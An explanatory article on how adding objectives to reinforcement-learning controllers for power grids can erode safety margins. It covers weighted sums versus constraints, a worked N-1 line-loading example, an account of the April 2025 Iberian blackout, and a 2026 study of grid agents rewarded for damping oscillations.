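# Multi-objective trade-offs and safety in AI controllers for critical infrastructure

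## Goals, limits and safety margins in infrastructure control

Critical infrastructure is equipment that a society can hardly do without for even a few hours, such as power grids, water supply, data centre cooling plants and traffic signals. Automatic controllers run much of it. These programs repeatedly read the state of a plant or network and choose actions for it, often every few minutes. The simplest controllers serve a single purpose, as a thermostat does. Owners and regulators now want controllers to keep costs, carbon emissions and wear on the machinery low while maintaining a service that must not fail.

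These demands can be objectives or constraints. An objective, or goal, is a quantity the controller is designed to raise or lower, such as cost or emissions. A constraint, or limit, is a condition the controller must satisfy even when breaking it would improve an objective. The designer has some choice over which form a demand takes. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists environmental goals among the constraints on a power system, along with operating limits and regulatory compliance, while many controllers have lower emissions as an objective.

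Objectives in infrastructure control often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lake behind a dam. Storing water through the winter and spring provides irrigation later, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood its shores, and hydropower needs the same water. Adding a goal to such a controller changes which actions count as good, so the plant may run closer to its limits, or further from them, even though the limits stay the same.

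### Limits in a power grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations and wind farms to the places that use it. Its lines meet at substations, where generators and consumers also connect to the grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three conditions that operators must always meet: every line stays within its thermal limit, voltage stays within a safe range, and generation matches consumption.

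Power lines have a thermal limit because current heats them. An overloaded line can sag dangerously close to the ground, and the overload can damage cables and transformers, so operators or automatic devices often disconnect the line before the damage becomes permanent. Engineers express this strain as line loading, the power flowing through a line divided by its thermal limit, so a line at its limit has a loading of 1.0. Voltage has both a lower and an upper limit, and it rose too high in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

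Power grids are hard to run because operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town. Electricity spreads over the lines according to the laws of physics. When one line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to the others and may overload them. If those disconnect in turn, the failure cascades. A controller can steer the flows only indirectly. Topology control reroutes power by switching lines or reconnecting equipment inside substations, and van der Sar and colleagues consider its cost negligible. Redispatch changes the planned output of generators, which costs money because producers have to be flexible. Curtailment reduces the available output of wind and solar plants.

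Because one failure can start a cascade, operators check whether the grid could withstand a failure as well as whether it is within limits now. A grid has N-0 security when every limit holds with all equipment in service, and N-1 security when every limit would also hold after the loss of any single element. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs transmission in the European Union, uses this distinction to define official system states. In the normal state, limits hold now and would hold after any outage the operator has listed as plausible, given the remedies available. In the alert state, limits still hold, but at least one listed outage would break them even after remedies. In the emergency state, at least one limit is already broken. Operators must simulate the listed outages at least once every 15 minutes.

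The European rule is slightly less strict than the textbook form of N-1 because it lets safety depend partly on the operator acting successfully after an outage. A line may then exceed its permanent rating for a short time if the operator has prepared a remedy and can carry it out within the time the overload allows.

The safety margin is the distance between the present operating state and the nearest limit. For an operator bound by N-1, the nearest limit is usually the one that an outage would push the system towards. A line loaded to 0.80 of its limit already fails N-1 if the loss of a neighbouring line would add 0.30, because its loading would then reach 1.10.

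Law and practice treat safe and reliable operation as a requirement rather than one preference among several. The European Commission tells European operators to choose the most effective and economically efficient remedies, and to favour those that leave the most capacity for cross-border trade, "while satisfying all operational security limits". In the United States, the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves reliability standards that become legally enforceable, with substantial monetary penalties for violations. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, calls grid operation safety-critical and wants any AI used in it to follow a safety-by-design framework.

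The ranking has exceptions, however. European law lets the operator decide against remedies that cost money when a problem has only local consequences and needs no coordination with neighbours. The operator may therefore legally trade some security for lower cost, within limits set in advance.

A controller's safety profile includes how often, how badly and under which conditions it breaks its limits, and how much margin it keeps the rest of the time, so one number cannot describe it. The indicators that European grid operators report each year cover much of this: tripped lines and generators, energy not delivered to customers, voltage excursions and their duration, and time in the alert and emergency states. Most of these measure failures after they happen. Time in the alert state comes closest to measuring lost margin, because a grid can spend hours in that state without customers noticing.

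### Learning from reward

A human expert can write a controller's rules by hand, or the controller can learn them. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number calculated after every action using a formula the designer wrote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the controller receives the state, selects an action, receives a reward, and enters a new state. The policy is the rule that turns an observed state into an action. Modern systems usually store it in a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that rewarding actions become more likely.

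An episode is one complete run through the loop. In Grid2Op, the open-source grid simulator of the French operator RTE, each episode is a sequence of grid states five minutes apart, and it ends early if the controller lets a consumer or generator be disconnected from the network. Traffic control and data-centre cooling have no natural end, so a designer who trains on episodes has to choose when each one ends.

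Training does not aim at the next reward alone. The usual target is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The discount has a consequence for safety that is easy to overlook. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a blackout 100 steps ahead, a little over eight hours away, counts for only about 37 per cent of what it would count for now.

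A second consequence is that a policy can be optimal and still choose badly in states it never visits, because those choices do not affect its score. *Robust Markov Decision Processes (2026)* shows this mathematically. If no training episode includes the loss of a certain line, for example, the score does not reflect how the controller would behave after losing it.

Designers of learned controllers often write a safety limit into the reward as a penalty. Van der Sar and colleagues report the reward formula for one of the two winning entries in RTE's 2019 competition for grid controllers. The controller received −100 when the grid failed. At every other step it received, for each line, the difference between 0.95 and the line's loading, with an extra factor α on lines above 0.95. The test grid had 20 lines. At an average loading of 0.45, with no line above 0.95, the controller earned 20 ×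 0.5 = 10 per step, so the explicit penalty for a collapse equalled the reward from ten ordinary steps. A collapse also forfeits all later reward, so the total loss is larger. That loss is still finite, however, and another objective with a large enough weight can outweigh it.

### Weights and the compromises they miss

The most common way to combine objectives, according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results into a single score. This method is a natural choice where prices can serve as the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where each mineral's weight is its market price per kilo.

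No market price relates spare capacity on a power line to a tonne of carbon dioxide, so designers set the weights between such goals by hand. They guess, train the controller, watch what it does and adjust. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" because the designer sees only the policies that result from the weights tried. Outcomes also don't necessarily scale with weights, so doubling the reward for power output may not double the output. Hayes and colleagues also object that whoever sets the weights for a lake decides how much flood risk a harvest is worth, and in practice that is an engineer rather than the public body responsible for the lake. Wind farm operators likewise use their expertise to set the weights between power output and mechanical load, even though nobody has fully worked out how control actions affect future maintenance costs.

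Differences in units can also distort the trade-off between objectives. Line loading runs from 0 to about 1, while an hourly fuel bill may be many thousands of euros. If the raw figures are added with equal weights, loading has almost no effect on the score. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call this the objective calibration problem in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* and regard it as unsolved in general.

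Even with perfect calibration, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Comparing policies without weights requires the concept of dominance. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so no policy on the front can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

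Suppose that a controller has two objectives, savings and spare capacity, with higher scores better, and that only three policies exist. Policy A scores (10, 0), with ten for savings and nothing for spare capacity. Policy B scores (0, 10). Policy C scores (4, 4). All three lie on the Pareto front, since C beats A on spare capacity and beats B on savings. Now give savings the weight a and spare capacity the weight 1 − a:

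- A scores 10a.
- B scores 10(1 − a).
- C scores 4a + 4(1 − a) = 4.

For C to win, a would have to be both below 0.4, so that 10a is below 4, and above 0.6, so that 10(1 − a) is below 4, which is impossible. Whatever weights a designer tries, only the two extremes will appear, with a sudden jump between them at a = 0.5. Had C scored (6, 6), every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it. Whether a weighted sum can select a compromise like C depends on the shape of the front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as well established that weighted sums recover only the convex parts, those that bulge outward.

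Randomizing between policies can solve this problem mathematically, but for infrastructure the average is often the wrong thing to look at. A controller that tosses a coin between A and B scores (5, 5) on average, which dominates C. Roijers and colleagues show that a policy that alternates between extremes can do the same, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* notes that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy once policies may be random. But a grid with ample spare capacity on Mondays and none on Tuesdays fails on a Tuesday, even though its average spare capacity is moderate. Roijers and colleagues also remark that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

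Other scoring rules do find C. Tchebycheff scoring measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With the ideal at (10, 10) and equal weights, A falls short by 10 on spare capacity, B by 10 on savings, and C by 6 on each, so C scores best. The drawback is that standard training methods rely on rewards that add up from step to step, and a largest shortfall does not. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that replacing the weighted sum with a smooth version of the maximum in a popular training algorithm produced updates far outside the range the algorithm is meant to enforce.

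A constraint can also select C. If a policy must score at least 3 on spare capacity, A fails, while B and C qualify with savings of 0 and 4, so maximising savings selects C. A constraint also ranks policies differently from any weight. According to Roijers and colleagues, a policy that violates a constraint is inferior to every policy that meets them all, however well it does on the objectives. However, some constraints apply only to the average. A constrained Markov decision process, for example, maximises reward while keeping expected safety cost under a set budget. Under an average requirement, a controller could run A 70 per cent of the time and B the rest, which scores (7, 3). This mixture saves more than C but leaves no spare capacity most of the time.

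### One line, two goals

A single power line is enough to show how an added goal uses up margin. Let x be the loading of the line, as a fraction of its thermal limit, and let the controller choose x by switching and redispatch so as to minimise

4(x − 0.6)² + w(x − 1)².

The term 4(x − 0.6)² represents the goal of keeping spare capacity and is smallest when the line runs at 60 per cent. The added goal, w(x − 1)², has weight w and favours a full line, perhaps because cheap wind power is available at the far end. Suppose also that an outage elsewhere in the grid would add 0.30 to x.

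The minimum lies where the slope of the total is zero:

8(x − 0.6) + 2w(x − 1) = 0, which gives x = (2.4 + w) / (4 + w).

Without the added goal (w = 0), the line runs at 0.60, and the outage raises its loading to 0.90. With w = 1, the best loading is 0.68, which rises to 0.98 after the outage, just under the thermal limit. With w = 4, the best loading is 0.80, which rises to 1.10, an overload. All three cases look safe in normal operation, since even 0.80 is well below the limit, but with w = 4 the grid has only N-0 security and no longer N-1 security. Under the European rules, an operator with a remedy at hand might still tolerate the 1.10 loading for a while, but would then depend on the remedy working.

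The figures also support the warning about weights. Raising w from 0 to 1 changes the loading by 0.08, while raising it from 1 to 4, a step three times as large, changes it by only 0.12. Someone who had tested w = 1 and found it harmless could not have worked out from that result that the danger starts at w = 4/3, where the best loading reaches 0.70.

Now the designer imposes the missing limit. Since the outage adds 0.30 to the line's loading, the loading beforehand must be at most 0.70. For w up to 4/3, the limit doesn't change the optimum. For any larger w, the unconstrained optimum is above 0.70, so the best permitted loading is 0.70.

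| Weight w | Best loading without the limit | Loading after the outage | Best loading with x ≤ 0.70 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4/3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 5.2 |

The last column is the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the total would fall per unit of extra loading if the limit were relaxed slightly. At x = 0.70 the slope of the total is 8 × 0.1 − 2w × 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.6w. When w exceeds 4/3 the slope is negative, so loading the line slightly more would lower the total, but the limit prevents it. The multiplier is then 0.6w − 0.8. At w = 4 it is 1.6, so relaxing the limit from 0.70 to 0.71 would lower the total by about 0.016. At w = 10 the same relaxation would lower it by about three times as much.

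The multiplier is also the penalty per unit of loading that would lead the controller to the same choice without the limit. At w = 4, replacing the limit with a penalty of 1.6 per unit still gives a loading of 0.70. If someone later raises w to 10 without changing the penalty, the best loading becomes 0.83 and the line overloads after the outage, at 1.13. The limit would have kept the loading at 0.70. A penalty is therefore a weaker safeguard than a limit, because it is correct only for the weights it was tuned for and must be retuned whenever someone adds a goal or raises a goal's weight.

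The 0.70 limit is safe only if the outage adds no more than the estimated 0.30. If it really adds 0.32, a line at 0.70 ends at 1.02. An error of that size could come from a slightly inaccurate meter, a simulation that simplifies the physics, or a change in demand in the minutes between two rounds of outage analysis. Without the added goal, the controller ran the line at 0.60 and could absorb an outage that added as much as 0.40. At w = 4 with the limit in force, it stays within the limit but has no margin for error. The added goal also keeps the line near 0.70 most of the time, whereas before it would have come that close only on unusual days.

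A designer can keep a reserve by setting a limit stricter than the physical one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) does this with a runtime check, a separate component that blocks any action predicted to load a line above 0.98 of its thermal limit. In the example, a limit of 0.65 would cover outages of up to 0.35, but it would also raise the multiplier at w = 4 from 1.6 to 2.4. Keeping the reserve therefore means giving up more as the added goal grows, which will give the people who want that goal more reason to argue for a looser limit.

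### How an added goal changes safety

An added goal most directly shifts the optimum, so the controller behaves in the same way as before but settles at a different point. The shift can go in either direction. The added goal in the example could instead be w(x − 0.4)², which favours a lightly loaded line, perhaps to reduce electrical losses or ageing. With w = 4, the best loading then falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the line carries only 0.80 after the outage. Some designers add goals specifically to make operation safer. For instance, the grid controller in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) earns reward for damping oscillations in the grid.

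Smith and colleagues generalise from this possibility, arguing that when there are several objectives, each serves as a safety objective against the others. In the worked example, this is true of the term that values spare capacity, which counteracts the incentive to fill the line, though less so as w grows. The argument fails where two goals favour the same risky action, as lower cost and lower emissions may both favour filling the line with cheap wind power. Smith and colleagues also concede that more objectives can combine in exponentially more ways, so adding them may not make behaviour easier to predict.

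Adding a goal can also lead a controller to take new kinds of action. Most of the competition controllers that van der Sar and colleagues survey have an activation threshold. While every line is below a set loading, they leave the grid as it is or, at most, return it to its standard layout. Once the reward includes cost or emissions, the controller has a reason to switch equipment or redispatch generators even when every line is below that threshold. Such actions carry risks that line loading does not measure. The European Commission requires operators to weigh the chance that a remedy fails, and names short circuits caused by topology changes among the dangers. The line example cannot show this effect, because its only action is to set x. To find it, an evaluator has to compare which actions the controller takes, and how often, with and without the added goal.

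Lost margin is the hardest effect to see because it can occur without any violation. The line held at 0.70 and the line held at 0.60 both avoid overload in service and after an outage of the predicted size. Their results differ only when the outage is larger than predicted, so a test that counts violations has to include such outages or also record the distance to the limit.

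## The 2025 Iberian blackout: damping oscillations and rising voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply a few minutes after grid operators had stopped a series of power oscillations. Human operators, not an AI controller, did this by following a protocol that the French and Spanish operators had agreed, and the same steps raised the voltage. Both oscillations and high voltage can black out a country, so two reliability requirements conflicted.

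More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. To investigate, ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts led by people from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's 472-page final report.

### Why damping raises voltage

Electromagnetic forces acting through the power lines keep the rotors of conventional generators across continental Europe turning in step. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, compares the rotors to balls joined by elastic strings. When one string is cut, the balls start to bounce. A similar disturbance in the grid makes generators in one region swing against those in another, and power surges back and forth between them.

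Damping is the rate at which the swings die away. Engineers express it as a percentage called the damping ratio. At zero the swings never fade, and below zero they grow. At 5 per cent, which many operators treat as the minimum, each swing is about 27 per cent smaller than the one before. Ignoring an oscillation can be disastrous. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 1996 blackout in western North America, when swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in some seventy seconds.

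Operators can improve damping by connecting more lines, which ties the regions together more tightly, and by sending less power over long distances. Both steps affect voltage through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy moves back and forth between coils and capacitors without doing useful work, and reactive power measures this movement, in megavars (Mvar). By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally. One of their tools is the shunt reactor, a large coil that they connect to the grid to lower the voltage.

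A power line acts as both a capacitor and a coil. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current, which changes a great deal. Suppose a line produces 100 Mvar and, at its present current, absorbs 100. Operators reconnect an identical line beside it. Each line now carries half the current and absorbs only 25 Mvar, but still produces 100. Together they add a net 150 Mvar to the area, and the voltage rises. Cutting exports to halve the current on the original line would have added 75 Mvar.

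Spanish operators regularly use this effect in reverse, switching lines out of service to keep the voltage down. According to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the lines they reconnected on 28 April included some used for voltage control. The damping measures therefore partly undid earlier measures against high voltage.

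### The oscillations and the response

The first oscillation began at 12:03, lasted about five minutes and had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to a converter in southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that link solar and wind plants to the grid. The second oscillation began at 12:19, lasted about three minutes and had a frequency of roughly 0.2 hertz. It followed a well-known pattern in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe.

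As Bialek recounts, Spain's operator reconnected ten lines (Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count eleven) and reduced exports to France by turning down plants in the south. It also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the oscillations had briefly pulled the voltage low. Each of these steps raised the voltage. The operator also switched the direct-current link with France to a constant flow of power, which had no direct effect on voltage.

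The oscillations stopped, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate from grid measurements that damping rose from near zero to about 6 per cent in the first episode and about 4 per cent in the second. At those values, swings halve in about 3 and 14 seconds respectively. The first figure is uncertain because an oscillation driven by a faulty converter also ends when the converter stops driving it.

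EPRI is more critical and calls the plan relatively ineffective, because it estimated damping close to zero during the oscillations. But its estimates for the last half hour before the blackout come from around 12:04 and 12:19, near the start of each episode, when the measures had had little time to work. EPRI's stronger argument is that oscillations kept returning that morning, so the measures had not removed the cause. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which predates the final report.

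Whether the operators needed every measure is harder to tell. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested extra lines in a standard model with four generators, at high and low power transfer between its two regions:

| Transfer between regions | Damping with two lines | Damping with four lines |
|---|---|---|
| High (about 500 MW) | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Low (about 85 MW) | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Doubling the lines more than doubled the damping at high transfer but barely helped at low transfer. Starting from the weakest case, adding lines and cutting the transfer together gave less damping than adding lines alone, although each step would push the voltage up. The model is far too small to represent Spain's grid, but it shows that the benefit of a damping measure depends on the state of the grid. The rise in voltage also depends on it, because a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs.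 Reconnecting lines in a lightly loaded grid may therefore add the least damping and raise the voltage the most.

### From high voltage to collapse

By 12:32 the oscillations had gone and voltages on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network were under 420 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of press briefing slides, describes the voltage rise after the damping measures as natural and still within the operating range.

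Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the reduction removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. Small solar and wind units also disconnected, some for reasons nobody has established.

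At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 megawatts of generation that had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. Losing that absorption raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts tripped near Badajoz, and a second later 928 megawatts tripped across several provinces. From 12:33:18 the voltage in southern Spain rose steeply, and each new trip caused further trips.

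As generation disappeared, the frequency fell, and automatic load shedding, the standard defence against a shortage of generation, cut off consumers. But many of those consumers had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them also lightened the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. The investigators found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. The last link to France tripped at 12:33:24, less than a minute and a half after the voltage began its final rise.

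### How much the damping measures mattered

The panel found no single root cause. Its diagram of causes includes lower line loading after the damping measures, along with several long-standing weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

Spain allowed grid voltage to reach 435 kV, while operators in most of Europe work to a limit of 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so Spain's limit left almost no margin before they could disconnect. Some had protection set to trip even earlier than the rules allowed.

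Conventional generators, which can adjust their reactive power continuously, contributed less to voltage control than planned. Only ten conventional plants were providing this service, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the solar plants were. Under the Spanish rules, a generator counted as delivering the service if it met its reactive power target in at least 9 of 12 samples an hour. The rules did not require a particular speed of response or set a financial penalty for falling short. Several generators failed to meet even the 9-of-12 threshold on the morning of the blackout, though the panel did not conclude that they had broken the rules.

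Operators also had to switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in service, and they had no time to connect the rest. Some of the missing capacity was a second, less direct effect of the damping episode, because operators had disconnected those reactors minutes earlier when the oscillations pulled the voltage down.

The panel gives these weaknesses more weight than the damping measures. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a UK Energy Research Centre commentary, quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. According to Power Magazine's summary of the final report, the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout, but they and the response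 to them affected the state of the grid when it happened. Bialek gives the damping measures more weight than the panel does. He identifies the interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause, made worse by poor voltage control.

The panel's ranking fits the timing better. In the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise, operators were reconnecting reactors and the voltage was fairly stable. Something other than the oscillation must have pushed it up again, and that was the drop in renewable output. Nobody can apportion the blame precisely, though. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that plant owners had no fault recordings for some of the early trips, so their causes remain unknown.

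### From operators to automated controllers

The protocol was equivalent to a controller's policy. The French and Spanish operators had strengthened it after an oscillation in December 2016, when Spain had fewer solar plants and more conventional generators to hold the voltage. It damped the oscillations again in 2025. The operators kept the transmission voltage within its limit while they carried out the protocol, but their actions brought the voltage closer to the level at which plants disconnect.

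An automated controller rewarded for damping, like the grid agent trained to improve it, could do the same even with a hard limit of 435 kV, because that limit would not have stopped the measures taken on 28 April. A limit of 420 kV would not have flagged the first large trip either, because the voltage on the 400-kV side at Granada was 417.9 kV. The protection that tripped the plant responds to voltage on the other side of a transformer. Transformers can adjust their ratio to compensate for a change in grid voltage, but they typically wait tens of seconds, and the relay may act first. A constraint on transmission voltage alone therefore does not limit the voltage that trips the plant.

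Penalizing recorded violations would not have captured the danger either. Under Europe's official scale for grading incidents, high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the panel's classification, reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds, and the earlier oscillations met none of the criteria. A controller trained against those criteria would have received no penalty for voltage or oscillations until the collapse.

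The blackout offers some evidence that automation has the same weakness. Automatic load shedding responded to frequency as designed, but it worsened the overvoltage. The renewable plants' controls kept to their fixed ratio, so they absorbed less reactive power when the grid most needed it. These devices are much simpler than a learned controller, but both handled one quantity correctly while making another worse.

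Part of the delay came from manual voltage control, which the panel concluded was too slow for the last 38 seconds. It recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, which France already uses on about half of its equipment. A controller that could switch the reactors might have kept up for longer. But a faster controller would also be more likely to act on outdated security checks, unless it checked every action before taking it. The software that checks a grid's security typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, and EPRI found that in one ten-minute period that day, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of the direct-current link.

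On 28 April, experienced operators noticed the kind of danger that can be missing from a controller's reward. Recordings that Endesa supplied to EPRI show them discussing the shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south. They cited the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to bringing in more, and they did not restore the lost margin.

Albustami and Taha propose a check that would show this margin to whoever is in control. For each possible action or failure, it predicts how far the voltage will rise at every overvoltage relay and divides the rise by the relay's remaining margin. If a relay trips at 110 per cent of nominal voltage and the voltage is now at 108 per cent, an action that adds 1.5 percentage points uses three quarters of the margin. A result of 1 or more signals a possible trip. In simulations, including one on a large model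 that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a further trip within the relays' time window and never declared a plant safe that then tripped within that window.

The method requires each relay's settings and the voltage the relay measures, and grid operators often have neither. When the data are too poor, the method does not certify the plant as safe. A controller bound by such a check could then be unable to approve any damping measure while an oscillation was growing. Its designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should let the oscillation grow or damp it without certification that the plant is safe.

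## Adding a stability goal to a grid-control agent

The most direct way to test the effect of an added goal is to train a controller with and without it and change nothing else. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, published in August 2026 by Ioannis Papadopoulos, Georgios Tsaousoglou and Johanna Vorwerk of the Technical University of Denmark, comes close to this design. All of its learned controllers, called agents, receive penalties for overloaded power lines. Half also receive rewards for damping oscillations, which Spain's operators were trying to do shortly before the Iberian blackout.

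### The test grid

The agents run a standard model grid with nine buses (connection points), three generators and three loads. An agent directly controls two of the generators. The third, called the slack generator, makes up any remaining difference between generation and demand. At each step the loads change and the agent takes one action. It can switch a line, change a generator's output by up to 50 megawatts, change a generator's voltage setting by up to 0.05 per unit (5 per cent of the nominal value), or do nothing. Voltage settings must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, so the software withholds any action that would move a setting outside that range.

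An episode lasts 20 steps. Most load changes are small, but each load may also jump once, typically by about half its nominal size. The chance of a jump is 20 per cent at each of eight steps in the middle of the episode, so about five in six load trajectories contain a jump. The authors had no real data on such changes and chose the numbers themselves.

Because training involves chance, two runs of the same design can produce different policies. The researchers therefore trained five agents of each kind from five random seeds, with 500,000 actions per agent. They then tested all ten on the same 500 load trajectories, which were not used in training. For comparison, they ran a business-as-usual policy that does nothing unless a line is overloaded or would become overloaded after an outage.

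### Measuring and rewarding damping

To calculate damping, engineers approximate the grid's equations near its present operating point by linear ones. The solutions are modes, which are patterns of movement that each have their own frequency and rate of decay. An oscillating mode corresponds to a pair of numbers σ ± jω, known as eigenvalues. Its swings grow or shrink in proportion to e^(σt), and ω is its frequency in radians per second. The damping ratio is

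ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

A mode that swings once a second has ω = 6.28. If σ is −0.5, its damping ratio is 7.9 per cent and its swings halve every 1.4 seconds. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single mode with negative damping can bring down the whole system. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore reward the damping ratio of the least-damped mode. Giraud and colleagues also distinguish feasible operating points, which meet every limit on loading and voltage, from stable ones, which recover after a small disturbance. A grid can be feasible without being stable, so an agent trained only on line loading does not learn to avoid poorly damped operating points.

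At every step the agent's reward is the sum of these terms:

| Term | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|
| Each line or transformer overloaded now (N-0) | −25 |
| Each overload predicted after the loss of one line (N-1) | −0.5 |
| Damping ratio of the least-damped mode | +20 × ζ, so 10% damping earns 2 |
| Survival | +1 |
| Change in generator output | −0.02 per megawatt |
| Change in voltage setting | −0.2 per 0.01 per unit |
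| Slack generator outside its power limits | −0.5 per megawatt |

If the simulator cannot find a valid flow of power through the grid, the agent receives −10,000 instead and the episode ends. The thermal-only agents have a damping weight of zero rather than 20, and everything else is the same. The N-1 term covers only the loss of lines, while the textbook definition also includes the loss of generators and transformers.

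The agents observe which lines are in service, how heavily each is loaded, what the generators and loads are doing, and the voltage settings. They do not observe the damping ratio, so an agent rewarded for damping has to learn from its rewards which grid states are well damped.

### Higher damping through voltage settings

The agents with the damping goal averaged between 56.6 and 58.9 points per episode, depending on the seed, and the thermal-only agents between 51.2 and 53.0. Business as usual averaged −7.2, mainly because the slack generator exceeded its power limits. The ranges for the two kinds of agent do not overlap, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

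The scores are partly circular, however. The evaluation used a damping weight of 20 for every policy, including the agents trained with a weight of zero. Agents trained for damping should score higher under that weighting, so the scores mostly confirm that training worked. They also show that the thermal-only agents did not neglect damping badly. Survival can contribute at most 20 points per episode, and every other term except damping is a penalty. Since the thermal-only agents averaged about 52 points, at least 32 must have come from damping, which corresponds to an average damping ratio of at least 8 per cent. The same calculation gives at least 9.4 per cent for the agents with the damping goal.

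Direct measurements of damping do not depend on the weights. For all five seeds, the agents with the added goal reached markedly higher damping by the end of an episode than either the thermal-only agents or business as usual.

Thermal violations were rare in both groups. The largest average N-0 penalty for any agent was 0.05 per episode, or 25 points over 500 episodes, which is the penalty for one overload. The largest average N-1 penalty, 0.021, corresponds to 21 predicted overloads in 10,000 steps. The five agents with the damping goal took 50,000 steps in total without a failed power-flow calculation or a state with negative damping, although this does not rule out rarer failures.

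The clearest change in behaviour was that only agents with the damping goal used voltage settings, though both kinds redispatched generators. This is because moving a setting by 0.05 takes 1 point off the reward, and a thermal-only agent rarely gains anything in return. An agent with the damping goal recovers that point after ten steps if the move raises damping by half a percentage point. Papadopoulos and colleagues find this reassuring, because grid operators also prefer voltage control to redispatch for improving damping. But the added goal also led agents to use a control that can cause its own kind of failure.

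### What better damping is worth

In the episode with the highest damping, an agent with the damping goal ended at 15.37 per cent, compared with 7.78 per cent for business as usual with the same loads. At 15.37 per cent, each swing is about 62 per cent smaller than the one before, compared with 39 per cent at 7.78, so an oscillation falls below a tenth of its original size after three swings instead of five. In simulations of a sudden 50 per cent increase in one load from these two operating points, the voltage oscillations died away faster at the better-damped one.

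They also tested resistance to large disturbances by measuring the critical clearing time. A short circuit disturbs the balance between the mechanical power driving a generator and the electrical power it can deliver, so the generators' rotors drift apart. If protective equipment removes the fault soon enough, the generators synchronize again. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last before at least one generator loses synchronism with the others, so a longer time is safer. They simulated faults at every high-voltage bus for the final states of 20 episodes and recorded the shortest critical clearing time for each. In all 20 episodes, this time was longer with the damping goal than under business as usual.

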